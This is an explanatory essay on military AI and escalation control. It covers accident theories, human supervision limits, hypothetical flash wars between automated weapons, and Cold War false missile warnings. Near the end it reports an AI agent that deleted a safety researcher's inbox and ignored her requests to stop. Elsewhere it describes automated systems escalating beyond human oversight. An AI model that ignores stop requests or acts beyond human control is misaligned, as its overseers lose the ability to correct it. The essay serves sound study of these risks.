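# Whether the speed and complexity of military AI exceed the capacity of armed forces to control escalation

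## Escalation, military command and theories of accidents

Escalation control is the effort of governments and armed forces to keep a conflict within limits they have chosen. Strategists developed most of its vocabulary during the Cold War, when a clash between the United States and the Soviet Union could have ended in a nuclear exchange. Artificial intelligence (AI) has renewed interest in the subject. Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, describe how armed forces increasingly build AI into decision-support systems, software that helps commanders weigh information and options. Some analysts fear that these systems will make war too fast and complicated for any military organisation to supervise, so that an error could lead to a war nobody chose. Their concern connects research on how conflicts escalate with research on why complex technology fails, two subjects that scholars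 long studied separately.

### Kinds of escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. Introducing a new type of weapon can escalate a war, as can attacking a city that both sides had spared. Johnson (2021) stresses in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* that escalation is a matter of perception, and that one side may escalate without realizing it. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, Italy refused to host American F-117 stealth aircraft because it thought their arrival highly escalatory. American officers saw little difference between a 2,000-pound bomb from an F-117 and the same bomb from an F-16.

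In deliberate escalation, a government knowingly crosses a threshold because it expects to gain. Germany did so in 1917, when it ordered its submarines to sink merchant ships without warning, hoping to cripple the British war economy. Inadvertent escalation also begins with a deliberate act, but the side that takes it does not expect the other side to see it as escalatory. In 1950, United Nations forces advanced into North Korea after American leaders had considered and dismissed the chance that China would intervene. China sent its army, and the war went on for more than two years. Accidental escalation results from an act that the responsible commanders did not intend. On 24 August 1940, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities systematically.

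Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation require different remedies. Threats can deter deliberate escalation but not inadvertent escalation, because a government that does not know it is near a threshold has no reason to hold back. It needs information about what its opponent will not tolerate. Commanders need reliable equipment, clear orders and competent crews to prevent accidents.

The bombing of London also changed the war only through other people's decisions. Johnson points out that a single chain of events can involve more than one kind of escalation, and that some acts fit none of the kinds neatly. A commander who strikes because of a false alarm acts deliberately but on false information. Such cases matter a good deal for AI because a machine can supply the false information without firing a weapon.

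### From a sensor report to an order

Command and control means the people, procedures and equipment that let commanders learn what is happening, make decisions, and direct or stop their forces. An air defence unit works in five steps. A radar detects an object, the crew identifies it as hostile, friendly or civilian, someone decides whether to engage it, and someone fires. The fifth step is stopping, which may mean aborting a launch, holding fire on the next target or warning neighbouring units that the report was wrong. These steps can involve very few people. In a crew of the Patriot, the US Army's ground-based missile defence system, one officer both identifies the object and decides whether to engage it, while an assistant helps with information on the tracks and fires the missile, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004).

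Software can carry out any of these steps. It can turn radar returns into a track, label the track, rank it against other threats, recommend a weapon and launch it. If an army automates only detection and identification, a person still makes the decision, but that person relies on a label on a screen and may have no independent way to check it.

How much checking is possible depends on organisational capacity, meaning what a military organisation can check, understand, decide and stop in the time available, given its staff, training, procedures and communications. A headquarters that can tell a false report from a true one in an hour may be unable to do so in a minute.

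Engineers distinguish several degrees of human control over an automated weapon:

- Under manual control, a person carries out each step and the machine is a tool.
- With a person in the loop, the machine cannot act until that person approves.
- Under supervisory control, also called "on the loop", the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene.
- Under full autonomy, the machine acts and nobody is in a position to intervene.

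If the operator does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or lack of time, a weapon with a human in the loop does not launch its missile, but one with a human on the loop does. The MIT OpenCourseWare slides call these arrangements management by consent and management by exception. Armed forces can move a weapon from one arrangement to another during its life. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, from JAPCC, a military centre that studies air power, treats a person in the loop as mandatory during testing, training and early fielding, and supervision as a possible precautionary stage on the way to fuller autonomy.

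These labels describe the formal arrangement, and practice can drift away from it. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss problems it does not flag. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who spent 35 years working on the Patriot, concluded that an automated system in the hands of a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, according to the defence news site Breaking Defense. Human approval of each shot is therefore a weaker test of control than the human's ability to recognise a wrong one.

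### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow opened his book *Normal Accidents* (1984) with an example that Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* retells. On the morning of a job interview, your coffee pot cracks, and you lock the car keys inside as you leave home. Your neighbour's car has a dead generator and the bus drivers are on strike, so you miss the interview. Each failure is trivial and has a backup. Perrow attributes the missed interview to the way the failures combined rather than to any one of them.

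A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in ways that operators neither expect nor quickly understand. For example, someone getting ready for a job interview wouldn't expect a problem with the coffee to lead to a problem with the car keys. A system is tightly coupled when one event follows another so quickly or rigidly that there is little slack for correction. In Perrow's words, quoted in Maas (2018), *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, "there is no slack or buffer or give between two items". The interview was tightly coupled to the events before it because it had a fixed hour. If the employer had allowed the applicant to come any time that week, the same failures would only have made for an irritating morning.

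Complexity and tight coupling vary independently. In *Accidents, Normal*, his encyclopedia entry on the theory, Perrow contrasts a dam with a university. A dam is simple to understand but tightly coupled, since the failure of one part brings down others. A university is full of unexpected interactions but loosely coupled, because a colleague can replace an absent teacher and a dean can retract a mistaken decision. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow's chart places military early-warning systems in the same corner. It places "military adventures" near universities, among activities that are complex but loosely coupled. Anyone who expects AI to make wars uncontrollable is in effect predicting that it will make them as tightly coupled as nuclear plants.

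Maas argues that many AI systems are already opaque even to the people who run them, and can act so fast that a person supervising them intervenes too late. Maas makes an exception for uses in which a human organisation has to carry out what the software recommends, because the delay gives people a chance to notice errors. That safeguard may disappear between military rivals, and the extreme case would be a "flash war" between automated systems.

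### Three theories of accidents

Perrow developed normal accidents theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The theory assumes that every part of a system can fail, including the design, the procedures and the operators, so engineers add alarms and backups. But occasionally two or more small failures interact in a way no designer foresaw, get past the safeguards and confuse the operators. If the system is also tightly coupled, the failure spreads before anyone understands it. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not help, since each one adds parts that can interact.

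Perrow argues that better management does not solve the problem either, because complexity and tight coupling require opposite kinds of organisation. Tight coupling requires central control because events move fast, in a fixed order, and only the top of the organisation sees the whole. Complexity requires local discretion because only operators close to the equipment can make sense of small, odd interactions. In a military case, a radar crew might know that the radar has been behaving strangely all week, while headquarters knows that a ceasefire is an hour away. Whichever decides alone will lack important information, and there may be no time to confer.

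Perrow's theory of "system accidents" excludes the far more common accidents in which one component fails and better work could have prevented the harm. He also excludes the Challenger shuttle, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, because people made large and avoidable mistakes in all of them. Perrow observes that accidents seldom become catastrophes. Hundreds of chemical plants could have done what the Bhopal plant did, but a disaster on that scale also requires wind blowing toward a crowd of people who have had no warning. Accidental escalation has a similar structure, since a stray missile leads to escalation only if an opponent responds.

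High reliability theory began with the study of organisations that would be expected to have serious accidents but mostly did not. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) report on their time aboard American aircraft carriers, where the crews were young and almost everyone left within about forty months. They attribute the carriers' good record to constant training, overlapping checks and an unusual treatment of authority. For example, the arresting gear, the cables that stop a landing aircraft, has four engines that must be set correctly for each landing, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may listen in on the settings. By April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* had completed 250,000 such landings, which required about a million settings, with no recorded setting error that led to the loss of an aircraft.

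Findings on authority aboard aircraft carriers offer a reply to Perrow's dilemma. A carrier has a steep hierarchy on paper, but during flight operations decisions pass to whoever is nearest the problem. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has a duty to halt operations on seeing danger, and superiors do not punish a sailor who turns out to be wrong. Authority on the same ship can thus be centralised for some purposes and decentralised for others. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to keep people in control of fast machines, provided that it carries over to war.

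There are reasons to doubt that findings about high reliability organisations apply to the control of escalation. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the best-known cases were never complex and tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart so that there is time to correct a mistake, and a carrier in peacetime can delay or divert a landing. Safety and the mission also coincide in peacetime, when the aim is to get everyone back on deck, but they conflict in combat. Rochlin and colleagues concede that the trade-off between safety and effectiveness shifts in wartime. *Organizing for Reliability* also notes that the original studies looked at subunits of larger organisations, whereas control of escalation depends on the whole chain from a radar crew to a head of government.

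Dulac and colleagues also criticize Perrow. They accept his argument against piling up backups but say he overlooked other remedies. Engineers can remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the coupling, and these measures often make a system less complex. In their view, designers choose to accept accidents in such systems in exchange for speed and efficiency. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two older theories against near misses in the American nuclear forces and found Perrow's more convincing.

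In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) thinks that both camps begin their analysis too late, because they examine what armed forces do with a system after receiving it. His software development lifecycle theory starts earlier, when contractors are writing the software. American military programmes have usually followed a "waterfall" sequence: officials fix the requirements, contractors design and build to them, and testing comes near the end. The soldiers and sailors who will use the software have little say until testing, when changes are slow and expensive. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps that traced 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions to the concept stage.

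Ding argues that late feedback from users causes accidents in three ways. Programmers who do not know the work design confusing screens and controls. They also miss weaknesses that emerge only when crews use the system in practice. When users report a danger, the program may lack the money or time to remove it. Ding proposes developing software in short cycles and involving users from the beginning, though he grants that users cannot foresee every situation either.

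One of Perrow's criticisms of accident inquiries also applies to Ding's theory. Investigators who find two faults after an accident tend to blame them, and nobody examines the plants that had the same faults but no accident. Most military software has awkward screens and a history of ignored complaints, so finding these after a disaster is weak evidence that they caused it, unless one can trace how a bad screen led to the wrong decision.

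Ding sets out what a supporter of each theory should expect to find after an accident that involved software. In simplified form:

| | Normal accidents theory | High reliability theory | Software development lifecycle theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate trigger | A new and unexpected interaction between parts | A mistake that grew because operators failed to maintain safety | A predictable problem that nobody had fixed |
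| Role of the software | It made the system more complex and more tightly coupled | Operators lacked the training to manage it | Its developers had not taken in what users needed |
| When the important decisions fell | In design and in later operation | After the system entered service | During contracting and early design, often a decade or more before |
| Whose decisions mattered most | The military organisation that operated the system | The military organisation that operated the system | Contractors and senior procurement officials |

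Real accidents often show signs of all three causes, and one can lead to another. Poor development, for example, may produce a system that is needlessly complex or that no amount of training can make safe. Ding therefore looks for evidence that only one theory predicts. A known defect would support his own theory if it did not add to the system's complexity and better training could not have overcome it. A failure that surprised both the designers and well-trained operators would support Perrow's.

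For a military accident, these theories suggest asking whether there was time to correct the error, whether the fault was foreseeable, and whether someone could stop it. The study of escalation has to add a fourth question, whether the accident made the conflict worse. Perrow, La Porte and Ding offer little help with that question, because a reactor has no opponent who might mistake its failure for an attack or decide not to respond.

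## The argument that machine speed and complexity exceed the capacity to command

A military opponent can also exploit slowness. Since about 2017 several writers on military technology have argued that the resulting pressure for speed will make AI hard to control in war, even if most of the systems work well most of the time. The best known is Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons. The argument has five premises:

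1. Rivalry rewards faster reaction, so armed forces automate even where they would rather leave decisions to people.
2. Faster and more complex systems leave people less time to supervise them and less understanding of what they do.
3. Military organisations cannot expand supervision as quickly as machines expand the work that needs supervising.
4. Some errors, and some unexpected interactions between machines, therefore go uncorrected.
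5. In a crisis, an adversary responds to them before anyone can explain or correct them.

If all five premises hold, a conflict could begin or grow without any government choosing it. The argument depends heavily on the last premise, because an adversary that sees a strange move may wait rather than respond.

### Rivalry and the speed of reaction

A remotely controlled drone has to send its pictures to an operator and wait for an order. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, point out that a drone that needs no operator avoids this delay and gives the enemy no radio link to jam. An air force that keeps its operators would be at a disadvantage against one that does not.

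Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only for tasks that must be done faster than humans can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. But he conceded that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and would then have to decide how to compete. In an interview published in December 2025 by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Scharre recalled a blunter version of Work's question, about how the United States should respond if competitors "go to Terminators" and the machines' decisions are bad but faster.

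Scharre does not think officers are eager for any of this. American commanders generally say they want people in the loop, and armed forces tend to be conservative because nobody knows what will work until there is a war. He expects battlefield results to override these preferences. *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), which Scharre wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, describes how that could happen. One side attacks with drone swarms too large and changeable for human defenders to handle, so the other automates its defence.

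Chinese officers have reasoned in much the same way. Kania (2017) reports in *Battlefield Singularity* that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) feared falling a technological generation behind the United States, having struggled to keep up when American forces adopted information technology. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who headed the military's science and technology commission, warned, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" PLA researchers studied American programmes closely, as well as the 2016 match in which the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Influential PLA strategists took AlphaGo's victory as proof that AI could one day help to direct a war.

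Most of this evidence concerns what officials expect, which is weaker than evidence of what they have done. However, since at least the 1980s, some warships have had an automatic mode for shooting down incoming missiles, because a crew may not have time to deal with several at once. Scharre notes that forces have not used such modes widely in combat. So far, the pressure for speed has led to full automation only where forces must respond within seconds and the target is usually another machine.

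### The limits of supervision

One person can direct only a small number of subordinates. In *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre observes that military squads have generally had about seven to fourteen members. Above the squad, each commander usually directs three to five smaller units. He attributes these numbers to the limits of human cognition, which do not apply to software. A program could coordinate thousands of drones that each move independently. The officer in charge could set the swarm's goals and perhaps adjust them during the battle, but could not follow each drone's choices.

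An army can respond by adding supervisors, but they would need supervisors of their own, and every extra layer of command delays reports on the way up and orders on the way down. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman to argue that speed also pushes decision-makers toward quick, intuitive judgement and away from slow, deliberate reasoning. An officer relying on intuition is less likely to notice when a machine reports high confidence in a wrong answer.

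More time would not help an officer who cannot tell what the machine is doing. Maas cites estimates that commercial software contains 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which would mean at least 15,000 in a program of a million lines. Organisations that run hazardous technology well, such as the aircraft carriers that high reliability theorists studied, learn from close calls. Maas also suggests that operators of some machine learning systems may not recognise one, because nobody knows what it would look like. If so, a long record without accidents would be poor evidence of safety.

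Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, doubts that governments can contain the problem by restricting AI to small tactical tasks and leaving strategy to people. The OODA loop is the American air force officer John Boyd's model of decision-making as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Johnson argues that as machines take over more of the analysis, their predictions will become harder to separate from human judgement, and tactical uses will have strategic consequences. For example, a president deciding whether to retaliate for an attack could depend on the same software label as the radar crew.

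A hypothetical example shows what happens when software recommends targets faster than staff can check them. Suppose a headquarters has ten reviewers and a proper check takes 15 minutes, so together they can complete 40 checks an hour. If the software produces 120 recommendations an hour, the commander can cut each check to 5 minutes, or keep it at 15 and let the backlog grow by 80 an hour. With 15-minute checks, the backlog would reach 640 after an eight-hour shift, and the reviewers would need another 16 hours to clear it even if the software produced nothing more.

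When reviewers shorten their checks to keep up with more recommendations, the number of errors they miss can grow faster than the volume. Suppose that one recommendation in 20 is wrong, and that reviewers catch nine errors in ten when they have 15 minutes but only half when they have 5. At 40 recommendations an hour, two are wrong, and the reviewers miss one error every five hours. At 120 an hour, six are wrong and they miss three every hour, which is 15 times as many errors for three times the volume.

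If a person is in the loop, the backlog only causes missed opportunities, but with a person on the loop, the system acts on unchecked recommendations. The commander could also check only the recommendations that would do the most harm if wrong, or ask for twenty more reviewers. Most armies can afford thirty reviewers, but more computing power could raise the output to 1,200 recommendations an hour, and the headquarters would then need 300 reviewers. Scharre predicts in the CNAS article that "humans will not be able to effectively supervise everything AI is doing" and will have to trust it.

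### Flash war

A flash war is a hypothetical conflict in which opposing automated systems react to each other and escalate before people can stop them. Scharre presented the idea to general readers in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), comparing it to flash crashes in financial markets, in which trading programs have helped drive prices down sharply within minutes, as in May 2010. Regulators now use circuit breakers, which suspend trading in a stock when its price moves too quickly. Armies have no equivalent. Altmann and Sauer point out that international politics, unlike a stock exchange, has no authority that can enforce common rules on everyone.

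Altmann and Sauer describe how such a war might start. Two countries in a severe crisis have deployed swarms close to each other. Each swarm's software must react to signs of attack within a fraction of a second, because the enemy might destroy a swarm that waits. The software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, or a drone malfunctions, and one swarm counter-attacks when no attack has happened. The other side is then really under attack, so there is no longer a false alarm to discover. Neither country could have rehearsed the encounter without the other's software.

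Altmann and Sauer also give a harmless example of such an interaction. In April 2011, two Amazon sellers' automatic pricing programs reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was listed at $23.7 million. The example shows that two simple programs can produce a result that neither owner wanted. But the price took weeks to climb, one of the sellers intervened, and nobody had bought the book. To exceed the capacity to command, a military interaction would have to run much faster and do its damage before anyone noticed.

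A fast conventional clash, or the fear of losing one, could also raise the risk of nuclear war. Johnson warns in *Artificial intelligence, drone swarming and escalation risks in future warfare* that swarms could put nuclear-armed states in "use-them-or-lose-them" situations. Horowitz describes a slower route. A government that fears losing a conventional war within hours may prepare to launch its missiles on the first warning of an attack, or give local commanders permission in advance to launch them. It would take these steps in peacetime, because of what it expected AI to do, and they would make any later false alarm more dangerous.

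Suppose, using invented numbers, that two automated systems react to each other every 2 seconds, and that officers need 5 minutes to notice, reach someone with the authority to intervene and halt the exchange. The systems would react 150 times before the halt.

That result is alarming only if each reaction provokes another and neither system has a built-in limit. If each reaction has a 99 per cent chance of provoking the next, the chance that the exchange runs through all 150 steps is about 22 per cent (0.99 to the power of 150). If each has a 90 per cent chance, the figure falls to about one in seven million, and the average exchange ends after 18 seconds. A long flash war therefore requires systems that respond to almost every provocation. If one side's software had a built-in limit that made it stop after ten responses and wait for an officer, the exchange would end in about 40 seconds.

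The number of reactions also does not measure how serious they are. A hundred and fifty adjustments to a radar would hurt nobody. If each reaction were 5 per cent stronger than the one before, the last would be about 1,500 times as strong as the act that started the exchange, and if each were 5 per cent weaker, the exchange would fade to almost nothing. A two-second interval between reactions is plausible for programs that jam radars or attack computer networks, but not for missiles that take minutes to arrive.

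Engineers can thus prevent a flash war fairly easily if both sides want them to. But if one country's systems pause after ten responses and its enemy's do not, the enemy can fire an eleventh time without an automated response. Altmann and Sauer also accept that a flash war requires automated weapons on both sides, because otherwise one side has nothing that can react at the same speed.

### The battlefield singularity

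Some Chinese military writers predict a more general loss of control, which they call a battlefield "singularity". Chen Hanghui, of the PLA's Army Command College, wrote that the pace of combat would increase until the human brain could no longer cope and "must give up most of the decision-making power to highly intelligent machines". Kania explains that commanders would then move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". The retired American general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain have described something similar, called "hyperwar".

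A flash war could happen without a battlefield singularity. It requires only that two narrow systems interact badly for a few minutes, perhaps while people still run the rest of the armed forces. The singularity would be a lasting condition that armed forces could reach only by automating most of what they do. Unlike a flash war, it also raises the problem of how to end the fighting. Scharre asks how a government could make peace in a war it could not follow.

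Those who take the singularity seriously generally expect it to be a long way off. Scharre calls it unlikely in the near or even the medium term, and in 2025 and 2026 he still spoke of a timescale of decades. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, from the National Bureau of Asian Research, finds that PLA researchers regard AI-enabled battlefield command as the next development but expect it only in the distant future. Such forecasts depend at least as much on how quickly armies change as on how quickly AI improves. Scharre sees slow bureaucracies, slow procurement and a culture that resists change as the main obstacles to military adoption. A major war could quickly weaken all of them.

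Chinese writers also disagree with one another. Kania found no consensus in the PLA about taking people out of the loop, and its command culture could favour either choice. Senior officers like to centralise authority and sometimes bypass several ranks to direct small units themselves. Officers who distrust their subordinates might welcome a machine that replaces them, or might be just as reluctant to delegate to the machine. Jia and Wang (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (roughly, "The influence of AI technology on the form of war and its strategic significance"), accept that AI speeds up the decision cycle, but conclude that it does not undermine the stability based on nuclear deterrence. They add that AI helps to preserve a fragile balance between the great powers by strengthening their conventional deterrents. On this view, fast battles do not make war more attractive to a government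 that still expects nuclear retaliation. This is a good reason to worry less about deliberate attack, but it offers little reassurance about accidental or inadvertent escalation, where nobody has weighed the consequences.

### Whether AI suits war at all

The political scientist Jon Lindsay doubts that war at machine speed is coming. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* he remarks that it is just ten years away, "and it always will be". His argument draws on ideas he had developed with the economist Avi Goldfarb. Current AI makes predictions, in the broad sense of filling in missing information, such as what a photograph shows or which route is fastest. But a prediction is of little use without good data and a decision about what one wants. A weather model can give the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet. So as AI makes prediction easier,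 data and human judgement become more valuable.

Businesses can often supply both because they work within stable institutions. They have common technical standards, laws that others mostly obey and millions of similar transactions to learn from. Wars are rare and differ from one another, and enemies lie, hide and change their methods. Officers and politicians also disagree about what they are trying to achieve. Lindsay lists eight conditions under which machine learning tends to succeed, and finds that war is a bad fit for almost all of them. One condition is that the thing to be learned should not change quickly, so if AI did make war much faster, it would be harder for AI to learn how to fight.

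Lindsay's main historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to shoot down ballistic missiles partly with weapons in space. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the project because he thought nobody could write reliable software for it. Its designers would have to guess the characteristics of Soviet missiles and decoys, and could not test the system under realistic conditions before a war. Armed forces usually repair bad software in the field. The US Navy, for example, had flown programmers to its ships by helicopter. But a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

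This is a powerful objection to the battlefield singularity, since an army that hands most decisions to machines needs machines that can make them. It is a weaker objection to the possibility of a flash war, because armed forces may adopt AI even if Lindsay is right that it would perform badly in combat. He says that contractors and military services have an interest in overselling it and that outsiders find their claims hard to check. Work feared a rival whose machines made bad decisions quickly. Parnas's complaint about testing also closely resembles Altmann and Sauer's reason for expecting trouble when two swarms meet.

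Human judgement may matter more and still be in short supply. In the invented headquarters, a flood of doubtful recommendations makes the ten reviewers more important but gives them no more time. Johnson argues both that AI increases the need for human involvement and that dependence on AI makes unintended consequences more likely. Lindsay also expects military AI to create "unmanageable administrative complexity". He differs from Scharre mainly in expecting people to be overworked rather than absent.

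The division between machine prediction and human judgement has also become less clear since Lindsay wrote. Luisa Rodriguez, the host of the 80,000 Hours interview, suggested that language models can already consider the stakes of a decision and act cautiously when a warning makes little sense. AI agents also take actions rather than only making predictions. The CNAS article mentions a safety researcher at Meta whose agent began deleting her inbox and ignored her requests to stop. If Rodriguez is right, AI could do more of what Lindsay reserves for people. That would weaken his case against automation and also make automation less dangerous, though the Meta incident is a reason not to count on the added safety.

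### Choosing a slower pace

Commanders can decline to automate. Horowitz argues that many predictions of disaster assume armed forces will act against their own interests. Leaders want to keep their options open in a crisis, and officers want weapons that work as directed. The US government said in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the need for human control over such weapons. Scharre also argues that the armies that gained most from earlier inventions, such as the tank, were those that worked out how to use them, and that these were not always the first to have them.

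People are also better than machines at following the vague orders that crises require. Scharre's example is an order to use force in self-defence but not to start a war, which a soldier can understand without a definition of either term. Scharre thinks adding many autonomous systems to a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis would make it more brittle.

Horowitz expects a state to take fewer risks with automation the more confident it is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. By that reasoning, North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted to take those risks than the United States. Governments also have trouble knowing whether a rival has automated its weapons. Altmann and Sauer note that a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one can look identical, and that the difference may be a single checkbox in the software. A government could pass an inspection and change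 the setting minutes later. Altmann and Sauer suggest requiring weapons to carry secure recorders, so that inspectors could examine a suspicious attack afterwards. Such recorders might help to enforce a treaty, but an air force in the middle of a crisis could not use them to find out whether a rival's drones were waiting for human orders.

Rivalry therefore pushes armies hardest to automate decisions where the task is narrow, the deadline is short and a mistake seems tolerable. The pressure is much weaker where leaders can see that a mistake could start a nuclear war. But in a crisis, an exchange of fire between automated weapons at sea or in the air may leave leaders deciding whether to use nuclear weapons.

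### Using AI to buy time

Some uses of AI would give commanders more time. Scharre himself co-wrote *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), which argues that well-designed automation could make nuclear operations more reliable, reduce accidents and give leaders longer to decide in a crisis. A ballistic missile may take only 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, so software that recognises a launch sooner, or rules one out sooner, leaves more of that time for the decision.

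The disagreement is partly about which step of the process AI speeds up. Faster detection and identification give a country's leaders more time to decide, while faster firing gives their opponents less. The same country might gain three minutes for its own leaders with better radar software and take three minutes from its opponent's leaders with better missiles. Whether AI lengthens or shortens decision time may therefore depend on which side is deciding.

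Extra minutes are useful only if people use them to check the warning. Software that detects nuclear attacks would have to learn mostly from simulations, since there are hardly any real examples, and a crew that trusted it too much might use the time to prepare to retaliate. Horowitz describes three stages that trust in a new technology tends to go through. At first people overestimate it and fall into automation bias. Then, often after accidents, they trust it less than it deserves. Eventually their expectations match its performance. He thinks the first stage is the most dangerous, but in the second, officers might disregard software that correctly identifies a false alarm.

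### Four questions for past incidents

Horowitz concedes that there are logical arguments for both sides and too little evidence to settle the matter, because armed forces have only begun to bring AI into their nuclear systems. But there are decades of incidents with older or narrower automation, and some recent ones with AI. The four questions about time, foreseeability, intervention and escalation help show what each incident implies for the argument.

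An incident would support the whole argument only if all four answers favoured it. If a crew had no time to correct an error but the enemy did not respond, the incident supports the premises about supervision and leaves open whether such errors lead to war. History offers little evidence that they do. Horowitz and colleagues say there are no known instances of accidental war.

- Was there time to correct the error? The argument gains support if a competent, well-trained crew would have needed longer than events allowed. It loses support if the crew had enough time and used it badly.
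- Was the fault foreseeable? A surprising interaction of the kind Perrow describes supports the argument. A known defect does not, because an army can fix it without giving up speed.
- Could someone stop it? The argument gains support if nobody had the information, authority and equipment to intervene before the harm was done. A successful intervention counts against it, though less so if it depended on one unusual person or on luck.
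- Did it escalate? The argument gains support if an adversary responded to the error and made the conflict wider or more intense before either government could correct it. If the adversary waited, asked for an explanation or chose to ignore the error, people still controlled the step that matters most.

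## False missile warnings, 1979 to 1983

In October 1960, an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the warning system indicated a missile attack. Officers soon recognised the mistake, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified American documents. Three later false alarms are better known, two American (November 1979 and June 1980) and one Soviet (September 1983). None of the three involved AI, but in each case a computer indicated a nuclear attack and officers had a few minutes to decide whether to believe it.

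### The American warning system

The United States used satellites to detect the heat of a rocket motor and radars to track the missile itself. The two relied on different physical effects, so a single fault was unlikely to produce false warnings from both. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater (1980), described this cross-check as a critical feature of the design.

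The data went to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD analysed them and sent the results to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and a backup centre in Maryland. Because submarine-launched missiles could arrive within minutes, the three posts also received data on them directly from the satellites and some of the radars. An officer at SAC therefore had two displays of the same supposed attack, one from the sensors and one from NORAD.

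When something looked like a launch, duty officers at the four posts held a missile display conference, a conference call to evaluate the data. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and set off precautions such as readying airborne command posts. A missile attack conference would have included the president. Hart and Goldwater give these official counts:

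| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conferences on possible threats to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

The large numbers in the first row are counts of routine conferences, not computer errors. Each conference followed a real physical event, such as a heat source that resembled a rocket or a change in a sensor's position or settings. NORAD estimated that its computers and communications equipment also sent out false information two or three times a year. These failures are the most relevant to AI, but NORAD kept no record of them before June 1980.

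Two of the four threat assessment conferences concerned real objects. On 3 October 1979, a West Coast radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the call at 4 a.m. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) wrote that hearing NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system, and wondering how to use the four or five minutes left, was "a very chilling experience". The Pentagon's duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and the defense secretary, but held back because no second radar confirmed the track. In March 1980, Soviet forces launched missiles from the Kuril Islands during training, and one missile's possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*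 that the conference ended after five minutes, when the missiles had come down in Kamchatka.

### November 1979: a test that looked like an attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the next few minutes in a memo to President Carter, which Odom (1979) passed on in *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's staff did not at first recognise the attack as false and began their alert procedures, while the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed something was wrong. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the radars were working normally and had detected none of them, and the satellites had detected no launches. The officers concluded in less than six minutes that there was no attack.

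By then, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Accounts differ on whether the alert reached the nuclear forces. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. But according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown was writing within two weeks of the event and had access to the records, but he had a reason to reassure the president.

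A simulated attack that NORAD was using to test its computers somehow passed into the live warning display, according to the National Security Archive. Newspapers had reported instead that someone loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later admitted that the precise failure could not be reproduced. NORAD officials already knew of the general danger and had asked for a separate computer for testing, but their superiors had refused for lack of funds. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the Air Force built a separate test site after the alarm at a cost of $16 million.

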